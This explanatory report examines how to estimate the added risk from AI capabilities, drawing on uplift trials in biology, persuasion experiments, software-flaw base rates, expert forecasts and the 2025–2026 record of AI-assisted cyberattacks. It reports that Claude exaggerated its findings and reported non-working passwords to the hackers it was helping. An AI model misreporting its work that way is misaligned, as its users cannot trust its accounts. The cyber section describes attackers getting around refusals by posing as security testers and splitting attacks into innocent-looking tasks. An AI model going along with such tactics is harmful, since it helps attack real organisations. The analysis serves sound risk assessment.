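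The kind of task also matters, because answering a question is a single step and a laboratory project is a chain of them. Suppose a project has three steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all three is 12.5%. If AI raises the chance at every step to 60%, the total rises to 21.6%, so making each step a fifth more likely to succeed makes the whole project nearly three quarters more likely to succeed. But if one step has only a 5% chance and AI doesn't improve it, raising the other two to 90% still leaves the total at about 4%. In Active Site's trial, fewer than one person in five could assemble the DNA or produce the virus, with or without AI, and those two tasks kept almost everyone from finishing.

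AI did not help with every computer-based task either. In Zhang and colleagues' longest virology task, people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper that explained the method, so there was less for AI to find. Part of its advantage on other tasks may have come from finding information rather than working out how to use it. But the result is hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

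### Bad advice and newer models

After Active Site's trial, many people concluded that the main barrier for novices was hands-on skill. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks and found that bad advice was also a barrier. In the DNA assembly task it looked at, participants had to choose the right materials before doing any laboratory work, and a model should have been able to make this choice for them.

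In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many had asked for several kinds, and according to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong ones in their last attempt. Four others chose the right materials but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

Better advice might have raised the AI group's success rate to roughly 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group. This estimate assumes that all 60 people made the right choices and had the same 41% chance of success, in which case about 25 would have succeeded. The true figure would probably be lower, because the people who chose correctly were probably also more careful in the laboratory.

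Rodriguez and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. Active Site's result may therefore understate what novices could do now. Measuring that would take another trial, because people can fail to carry out a model's advice even when it is good.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) found other mistakes in newer models when it tested whether they could plan experiments that involve assembling DNA. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, produced a usable plan in 27% of the tasks that asked for a full one. With ten attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once in 36 of these 50 tasks. The failed plans typically looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew what the experiment required could see what was wrong. Ten plans of which one works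 are therefore valuable to an expert who can pick it out, while a novice would have to try them one by one.

Trials are slow compared with the release of new models. According to an organiser's account for METR, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four advanced models while it was running. The organiser proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between. This would work for models on a company's own servers, since the company could strengthen the safeguards if a trial found a problem, but not for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

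According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. This is a decision about precautions, and Anthropic made it without waiting for a trial to show that novices can succeed. It is compatible with Active Site's result, because a trial that can't rule out a doubling gives a cautious company little reason to relax them.

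### Novices or experts

Some people who study biological threats think trials with novices measure the wrong thing, because the people behind past attacks often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons before releasing nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. American investigators concluded that a senior researcher at an army biodefence laboratory posted the anthrax letters of 2001.

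Experts can also get more help from a model because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they are likely to benefit from a new model before novices do. If a company strengthens its safeguards only after novices succeed in a trial, experts may already have been getting dangerous help for a year or more.

There are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology, so probably none. Some experts can also make dangerous viruses without AI already, so a model would add less to what they can do.

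With these invented figures, there are 1,500 dangerous novices for every dangerous expert, so novices are the larger worry unless an expert is more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed. An expert might be, because a novice's chance of completing a whole attack may be close to zero. If a novice has one chance in a million and an expert one in a hundred, the expert is 10,000 times as likely to succeed, and experts as a group are the greater danger. But if AI raised the novice's chance to one in a thousand and left the expert's unchanged, novices would be by far the greater danger. The dispute is therefore partly about timing, since experts are the more urgent concern while novices still almost always fail.

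Trials with experts have found some uplift, though only in written tasks. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview helped biologists with doctorates write a detailed virology plan. Those with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, according to the model's *system card*, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests.

According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, plans written with Mythos contained 4.3 critical failures on average and none was complete, so a score of 0.64 doesn't mean that 64% of the plans would have worked. Plans written with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, and those written with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Since the older model did better than its successor, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

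If Mythos's advantage is real, the average score may understate it. If critical failures occurred independently, about one plan in 700 would have none at an average of 6.6 failures per plan, compared with about one in 70 at an average of 4.3. A moderate improvement in the average could therefore mean ten times as many flawless plans. Real mistakes aren't independent, because a careless person makes many, but anyone worried about a rare success should count the best plans as well as the average.

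In 2024, OpenAI ran a similar trial with GPT-4, in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on questions about making biological threats. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the difference fits the view that experts benefit more from a model.

An expert with a better plan may not do better in the laboratory. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less with laboratory work. The report concerns ordinary science. Google sells AI, so it had no obvious reason to play down the benefits.

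A laboratory trial with experts would be hard to run because experts vary in skill much more than novices do. One might be a recent graduate and another a professor with twenty years in virology, so if a trial split a few experts into two groups, one group could easily be stronger by chance. One solution is to give each expert one task with AI and a similar one without it, and compare the two results. Half of the experts would start with AI, in case people do better on their second task. The same design would suit people with a first degree in biology and a few months in a laboratory, who are far more numerous than professors and know enough to spot many of a model's mistakes.

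### Persuasion

An experiment on persuasion can measure the effect itself, because the model's words act directly on the person being influenced and nobody has to carry out a procedure first. The model's effect should be compared with that of the people a campaign or a fraudster could hire instead.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations to charity.

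This is better evidence of a dangerous ability than a test score, because people gave real money. But the conversations took place in writing, and in November 2026 the researchers added "in text-based dialogue" to their title. Canvassers normally work on doorsteps or by telephone, where their voice and presence help them. The result shows that AI is better than canvassers at persuading strangers in writing, and much online fraud and campaigning is also done in writing.

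People often worry that the assistant they use every day will slowly change their politics without their noticing. A single conversation in which a chatbot argues openly can't reveal that effect. Researchers could measure it by giving one group a chatbot that, for several weeks, covertly argued against their view of a policy whenever the subject came up. A second group would have one conversation in which the chatbot argued openly, and a third would have a chatbot that didn't argue.

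Suppose the covert chatbot moved opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation moved it by 20. The ability to persuade people openly would then have given the chatbot's owner little power to change their minds in secret. But secrecy might not explain the difference, because the covert chatbot's users might have read far fewer arguments than people who spent a whole conversation on the policy. A covert chatbot that raised the policy more often might have more effect, but users might notice what it was doing.

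A covert effect of 1 point could still matter if it reached enough voters. Everyone in an experiment has agreed to take part, but a campaign would first have to get voters to argue with its chatbot. If 2% of voters did so and each moved by 20 points, average opinion across the electorate would move by 0.4 points. An assistant used by half of all voters would move it by 0.5 points if it covertly moved each user by 1 point.

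## How to estimate the risk a capability adds

A trial can show that a model makes people better at something dangerous, but not how many more people will get hurt. That also depends on how many people want to do the dangerous thing, whether they try, and how much damage they do if they succeed. The usual way to combine these is to multiply them:

Expected yearly harm = people willing × chance that each attempts it × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

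Marginal risk is the difference between the expected harm with the technology and the expected harm without it. The estimate of harm without it has to account for whatever people would use instead, such as search engines, older models or hired help.

A model can change any of the four terms. Uplift raises the chance of success, but a model might also make each success more damaging or lead more people to try by making an attempt look easy. If any term is close to zero, the model may add little harm even if it greatly increases another.

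### A rare disaster

The figures in this example are invented, except for the uplift. Suppose 1,000 people in the world would be willing to start an epidemic, 1% of them try in a given year, one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and each success kills 100,000 people. That makes ten attempts a year and about one success a century. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, although nobody would die in 99 years out of 100.

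Suppose AI makes success 1.32 times as likely, the second estimate from Active Site's laboratory trial with novices. Expected deaths then rise by 320 a year, to 1,320. But Hong and colleagues gave that ratio a 95% interval of 0.69 to 2.35, so the true effect could be anything from 310 fewer deaths a year to 1,350 more. Even this range assumes that attackers resemble the trial's participants and that AI doesn't affect any other part of the attack.

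If the chance of success stays the same but 10% of the willing people try each year instead of 1%, expected deaths rise to 10,000. The extra 9,000 deaths are more than six times the highest figure in the uplift range. A laboratory trial can't detect this change, because everyone in it has already agreed to attempt the tasks.

If both changes happen together, expected deaths reach 13,200 a year. The number AI adds depends on why more people tried. If a famous attack inspired them and they would have tried without AI, AI adds 3,200 deaths a year. If they tried only because a chatbot made success look possible, AI adds 12,200.

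### A common crime

Suppose, again with invented figures, that criminals make 100,000 attempts a year to break into companies' computers and extort money. If 2% succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, the yearly loss is $400 million. (The number of attempts replaces the first two terms of the formula.)

If a new model raises the criminals' success rate from 2% to 3%, the loss rises by $200 million, from $400 million to $600 million. But companies can use the same model to find and repair their own weaknesses. If these repairs cut the success rate to 1.5% instead, the loss falls by $100 million, to $300 million. A test of how well the model hacks wouldn't show which outcome to expect.

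The saving could also disappear if attacks become cheaper and criminals make more of them. At a success rate of 1.5%, a one-third rise in attempts would bring the loss back to $400 million. James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, expects AI to cause a surge in cybercrime. Criminals have limited resources and prefer easy targets that pay well, such as healthcare providers. Lewis argues that cheaper attacks will let them go after more targets, including banks, which have better defenses than most.

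These two kinds of harm also differ in how soon anyone would notice a change. A rise from 2,000 successful extortions a year to 3,000 would be obvious within months if victims reported them. A rise from 1 epidemic a century to 1.32 would take many centuries to detect, so a government that waited for statistical evidence would in practice never act.

### Which attackers matter

The four-term formula treats everyone willing to attack as equally able. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled biological attacks by actors ranging from amateurs to governments. In their model, an attack is a series of independent steps, and more powerful actors are much rarer but more likely to complete each step. They found that if an attack happened, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, but that weak actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.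 If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits people most.

An invented example shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose one expert group has a 90% chance of completing each step of an attack, and each of 1,000 amateurs has a 10% chance. If the attack takes five steps, the group has a 59% chance of success, and the expected number of successes among all the amateurs is 0.01. If it takes two steps, the group's chance rises to 81%, but the expected number of amateur successes rises to ten. An AI system that removes whole steps may therefore change which groups are dangerous, as well as how dangerous they are.

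The dispute over novices and experts extends to states and terrorist groups. The online essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that most of the risk comes from the many people and groups who would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. Nelson has since taken a different view with Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the American defence agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction. Mauroni quotes them in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* as saying that AI companies focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglect states and terrorist groups. Both views could be right if the essay describes a future in which attacks take fewer steps.

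In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) put real estimates into a chain of this kind. He considered only individuals and groups of up to five who make a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. He imagined a future AI system that enables another 10% of science graduates to make such a virus in a laboratory trial and also helps them plan an attack.

| Righetti's central estimates | Without the AI system | With it, before any safeguards |
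|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are science graduates, who Righetti thinks are less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates. Six experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed his work and made their own estimates, which put the rise at 0.1% to 0.6%. Active Site's trial found no gain of the size he imagined, so these figures don't describe the models of mid-2025. Righetti concludes that a system that did provide such a gain would justify specific safeguards, much as governments responded to car accidents by requiring seatbelts rather than banning cars.

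### How many flaws attackers use

A *base rate* is how often something happens in general, before we know anything about a particular case. In hacking, one useful base rate is the share of published software flaws that attackers exploit. Each published flaw normally gets an entry in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 17,223 new entries in November 2026, nearly six times as many as in November 2025. Most of these flaws will probably never hurt anyone. When Microsoft announced 1,415 flaws in October, attackers had exploited one of them (Hinton 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

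Published estimates of the share range from under 1% to about 7%, mainly because they measure different things:

- CIO Dive reports that attackers exploited less than 1% of flaws in 2025, citing the security company VulnCheck.
- Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, another VulnCheck analysis, counts 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the flaws published in those six months, though some of the 495 were older.
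- Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* finds that attackers have at some point exploited about 6% of all published flaws. It uses data from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely each flaw is to come under attack.
- Mertens (2026), in *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS*, gives a range of 5% to 7%.

Much of the difference between estimates comes from how long they allow for a flaw to be exploited. In 2025, VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to have exploited, but only 47.7% had entered the catalogue that year. Dividing all 884 by the year's roughly 48,000 new entries gives an exploitation rate of 1.8%, while counting only the new flaws gives 0.9%. In Cyentia's data, 38% of exploitation attempts targeted flaws published more than ten years earlier.

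The ratio of exploited to published flaws in VulnCheck's data has fallen from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4%, and Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that it was still about 1.4% in November. The fall doesn't mean that attacks have become rarer, because the number of exploited flaws rose by 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. The American agency CISA had added 324 flaws to its own list of exploited flaws in 2026 by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Neither list measures damage, since attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

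A base rate helps in judging a claim like Anthropic's in May 2026 that Mythos had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws. If attackers exploited 1.4% of 10,000 flaws, that would be 140, and 6% would be 600. Exploiting either number of flaws could do great damage, but both numbers are far below 10,000.

This estimate is weak because it assumes attackers will behave as they did before. They have ignored most flaws partly because writing an exploit took skilled work. If a model can do that work cheaply, they may exploit many more. Garrity found little sign of this by mid-2026. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. But the typical delay between a flaw's publication and its exploitation had fallen from 120 days to 80, and few people outside selected organisations had access to the strongest models. By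 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

All these figures also leave out attacks that nobody noticed. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable computers as decoys. In the first half of 2026, it saw attackers use 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws against these decoys. Only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list.

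### When a capability helps defenders

HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a software update. Its designers meant it to resist attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the report.

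Each extra bit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving a key's strength in bits cuts that work by far more than half. If an attack on a scheme should take 2¹²⁸ steps, halving the scheme's strength reduces that to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

Nobody relied on HAWK yet, so the discovery didn't put anyone in danger, and the designers could solve the problem by withdrawing it. If HAWK had already been protecting millions of devices, the same ability to break cryptography would have been much more useful to attackers. They could have started work as soon as they learned of the weakness, while the devices' owners would have had to replace HAWK everywhere.

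For software already in use, the added risk depends partly on how many flaws the software has. Suppose defenders use a model to find and repair 15 serious flaws in a program, and an attacker then gets the same model and finds one of the original flaws at random. If the program had 20 flaws, there is a 75% chance that the defenders have already repaired the one he finds. If it had 2,000, the chance is less than 1%. In practice the odds may be better for defenders, because two people using the same model are likely to find the same flaws.

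Hinton reports that researchers at the security company Cisco Talos expect the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has searched through old code. That would help defenders, because attackers can't exploit a repaired flaw, but only if users install the repairs and programmers don't add new flaws faster than searches remove old ones.

Speed matters too. In VulnCheck's data, attackers exploited 23% of the newly exploited flaws on or before the day the flaws were published, so even an immediate repair would have come too late for some victims. Defenders have some time to repair the rest, and they can use it better if they know which flaws attackers are likely to choose. Cyentia estimates that a company using EPSS could cover as much of the risk as one that repaired every flaw rated 7 or more out of 10 for severity, with a sixth of the effort.

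Garrity judges that, for now, giving defenders advanced models is more likely to help them than to help attackers. This judgement is about software that its makers can repair, and it applies poorly to biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than installing an update.

### Whether states already had these abilities

A tool adds little risk if the people who would misuse it can already do the same things without it. In his article for CEPA, Lewis applies this argument to Mythos. He says Russia, China, the United States, Britain, Israel and a few others have "likely" had similar abilities for years, though at a higher cost. He offers no direct evidence, and outsiders would struggle to find any, because states hide their hacking tools and the flaws they know about.

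States, and even criminals, could already find unknown flaws and use them in serious attacks. VulnCheck reports that 56.4% of the flaws linked in 2025 to ransomware (programs that lock a victim's files until the victim pays) first became known because attackers were already using them.

But having similar abilities could mean getting the same results or getting them with equally little time and effort. A team that needs a month to write an exploit can attempt far fewer attacks than a model that needs one night, even if both can write the same exploit. Lewis says that America's main opponents employ thousands of hackers, perhaps tens of thousands. He grants that easier hacking would let these states do more, but argues that they already succeed so often that the additional losses would be small. He points out that China has hacked tens of millions of household devices. This shows that China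 can hack on a large scale, but not that it has little left to gain.

One rough test is whether attackers were already exploiting the flaws that Mythos found. If states had been finding and using the same flaws, some of those flaws should show signs of attack. Garrity traced 126 catalogued flaws to Anthropic's Project Glasswing and found only one that was ever confirmed to have been exploited. This is only slight evidence against Lewis's claim, because a state might save a flaw for years or use it against a few victims who never notice.

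Lewis also argues that in peacetime the major powers hold back because they fear escalation, not because they lack skill. If so, a better tool would change little for them, because it wouldn't make them more willing to attack. As Lewis says, it would mainly help countries and criminal groups that don't have skilled hackers. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that restricting Mythos would protect anyone from Russia or China in peacetime, but it doesn't show that giving Mythos to everyone would add little risk.

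### What experts' estimates are worth

When nobody can count attackers or attacks, analysts often ask experts to estimate the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute had a rare chance to check some of these estimates. Before Active Site's results were known, it asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) how many novices would complete the three core laboratory tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues give the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

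| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast for the AI group was about five times too high. The virologists knew the most about the work and made the least accurate predictions. However, the groups were small, and the difference could be due to chance.

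The institute also asked the forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. After learning the trial's results, 65 of them answered again. Nearly half didn't change their forecast, and the median fell to 0.2%.

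The forecasters were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift roughly doubled the estimated risk. This makes sense if novices account for only part of the risk. For example, if they account for a third and AI makes that third five times as large, the total becomes 2.3 times as large. The forecasters may have had other reasons. We can't check the estimates against events, because we should expect a year without an outbreak whether the true chance is 0.3% or 0.7%.

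*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts put the chance of catastrophe by late 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organisations and governments add no further safeguards. The highest reported figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

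Putting these percentages straight into a risk calculation would be a mistake. If 18 independent risks each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The categories overlap, so the experts' answers imply a somewhat lower overall chance, but it is still higher than most readers would guess from a single 10% figure.

The survey's definition of catastrophe is also very broad. It includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of financial loss, among other things. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, as an American government agency does. At that rate, $100 billion equals about 11,400 deaths, so the threshold for deaths is nearly ninety times as high as the financial one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent.

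The published percentages are averages, so a few high answers can raise them a lot. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the average is 9.9%, although nearly all the experts think the risk is small. The researchers say the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The survey is more useful for comparing the 24 risks, since many of these problems affect all of them. Dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks, were among the five risks that stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed practical safeguards.

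### Where the calculation fails

The number of people willing to attack is often the hardest term to estimate. Respondents to Righetti's survey estimated how many science graduates in every million would try to make an epidemic virus in a given year, and their answers ranged from about 0.01 to 100. The risk estimate is multiplied by this number, so it is also uncertain by a factor of 10,000, even if the uplift has been measured carefully. Righetti relied more on comparisons with past plots and other rare crimes than on the survey, and thought some of the high answers came from people who had misunderstood the question.

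Past plots are an unreliable guide to future risk, because police don't publicise every plot they stop. For ricin, a poison, public records suggest about one incident every three years in the United States, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so a rate from one decade may be badly wrong for the next.

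When the attempt rate is unknown, we can sometimes calculate how high it would have to be to justify a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would prevent the 320 deaths that AI added in the invented epidemic example. At $8.75 million a life, preventing those deaths is worth $2.8 billion. The example assumed that one in 100 willing people makes an attempt each year, but the safeguard would break even if only one in 2,800 did. Someone who doesn't know the true rate may still be confident that it is above or below that level.

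Multiplying the average chances of success at each step can also give the wrong answer when the steps are linked, as they often are, because people who are good at one step are often good at the next. Suppose an attack has two steps, and half of the attackers have a 90% chance of completing each while the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance is 50% at each step, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the skilled attackers complete both steps 81% of the time and the others 1%, so the true rate is 41%.

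Ability can also affect willingness, since people are more likely to try something they expect to work. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' success rate in the laboratory rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the share who try rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year, so an analyst who changed only the success rate could miss most of the harm.

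Finally, the result may depend mainly on a few extreme outcomes. In the invented epidemic example, every successful attack killed 100,000 people. If one success in a hundred killed 100 million instead, the average loss would rise to about 1.1 million deaths, making the expected harm eleven times as large. The historical estimates Righetti compared show a similar effect. Most imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

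Even his headline figure depends on how he summarised his simulations. Multiplying a 0.15% yearly chance by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, but he reports 2,000, the median of his simulations. The worst simulations barely affect the median. The average takes full account of them, so it is usually the better figure for deciding how much to spend on preventing epidemics.

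## How to read the record of harm so far

Nobody knows how many people will try to misuse a model, but we can use past attacks to correct some of the guesses. By December 2026, people had used AI in enough real computer break-ins to test some forecasts about hacking. The public record appears to contain no serious biological attack aided by AI.

### AI in spying and break-ins

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks by a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed the group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Its members got around Claude's refusals by claiming to be security testers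 and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own.

The hackers chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its claims.

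Anthropic could see what its model was doing, so its account is unusually good evidence that AI did most of the work. But outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic didn't name the victims or publish technical traces of the attack. AI's share of the work also doesn't show how much harm AI added. The group relied mostly on free hacking tools, and a well-funded state team might have broken into the same organisations without AI, only more slowly.

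*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the American think tank CSIS, describes another case, in which a single hacker used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. The hacker directed every stage, but AI searched hundreds of servers and sped up the work on exploits. Claude Code refused at first, but within 40 minutes the hacker had got past its safeguards and was using it in a live attack.

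Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Its next batch of cases, from December 2025 to August 2026, included a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop. Bans are good evidence that people try to misuse a model, but they don't show how much damage those people did, and they leave out everyone the company failed to catch.

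### The rise in autumn 2026

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. For a while, those who doubted the warning seemed to be right. On 22 September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Experts had still not seen one on 3 November, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

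Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. These statements may not conflict, because an attacker can use AI without using any of the newly found flaws. But the apparent lack of a rise in late September may have reflected a delay in reporting, since the attacks had probably already begun.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used programs that let an AI model run ordinary hacking tools by itself. Security testers had designed these programs for authorised tests. The most popular, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. According to the NCSC, the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than those of human hackers, but exploited no new weaknesses. The attackers mostly relied on cheap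 open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that similar campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the American government's official term for AI.) Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI didn't identify the agencies or the attackers. The warning also gives no count of attacks or estimate of the damage, so it shows that the problem exists but not how large it is.

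Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to a regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. Its *Recent Trends in Leaks of Personal Data through Unauthorised Access* (2026) gives monthly totals.

| 2026 | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
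| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

Reports came in about five times as fast in early October as in September. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) mentions the suspicion that AI helped with many of these attacks, but the commission's figures don't record whether it did.

The figures also count reports, not attacks. The commission notes that a company and its contractor may both report the same event. On 13 November, an attack on a single service, KARTE, caused leaks at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than the 2,094 the commission received from April to mid-October. A private survey counted 52 leaks through such services in November, compared with fewer than ten a month until the summer. Some of the October rise may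 therefore have come from hackers choosing targets that hold many companies' data, which can increase reports without many more attacks.

### Who was right about hacking

The Five Eyes were right about the timing, since AI-assisted attacks rose within about three months of their warning. But the attackers the NCSC saw were using weaker models on old flaws, whereas many people had feared that the strongest models would find unknown flaws and exploit them on a huge scale.

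CSIS had made a similar argument after Anthropic announced Mythos. It said AI was making existing methods faster, cheaper and more accessible, and warned against designing policy around "speculative worst-case scenarios". CSIS was less accurate in calling autonomous attacks "largely aspirational". By December, the FBI was describing programs that automated most of an attack, from studying the target to stealing its data, although people still chose the targets.

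A decades-old method of attack can do more harm if AI helps hackers find more targets. Suppose 10,000 companies have each left a password exposed on the internet, and hackers searching by hand find 1% of them in a year and break into 100 companies. If AI lets them find 30%, they will break into 3,000. The NCSC says that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

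The companies could have prevented the attacks with basic security, which is a reason to spend money on it and weakens the claim that only restrictions on AI can protect them. But many of these companies had neglected it for years, and a warning won't make all of them change quickly.

The attacks are also weak evidence for restricting the strongest models, because the attackers mostly managed without them. The existing restrictions may still have helped, since attackers may have used old weaknesses partly because they couldn't get a model that was good at finding new ones. The NCSC says that current attack programs are noisy and easy to detect. A quieter attacker using an unknown flaw would be less likely to appear in its records, so clumsy attacks are probably overrepresented there.

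### Biology

The public record in biology consists of attempts that companies say they stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse as one of seven kinds the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO says Anthropic blocked research that could have led to biological weapons.

These cases are examples of potential harm. They show that some people ask a model for dangerous help, but not that those people intended an attack or could have carried one out. Some may have been legitimate scientists or just curious. Few details are public, so it would be a mistake to treat these cases as attacks that nearly happened, or to dismiss them because nobody fell ill.

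### What incident databases miss

Three public databases collect cases in which AI has caused harm, largely from news reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined them, removed duplicates and counted 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. AI models classified the incidents, and people checked a sample.

The study then compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. It could include only incidents where the companies involved had filed reports both before and after. In half of these cases, the company had never mentioned that kind of risk. The study calls these incidents "missed", meaning that they are missing from the companies' filings, though the databases do include them.

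How much company filings leave out depends on who is harmed. Filings covered the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation and concentration of power. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings are therefore a poor way to find what the databases have missed.

The databases depend on journalists, so they over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries and omit unreported harm. A company that quietly pays a ransom won't appear, nor will a fraud victim who never learns that the voice on the phone was computer-generated. Successful spying is especially likely to be missing because spies try to avoid detection.

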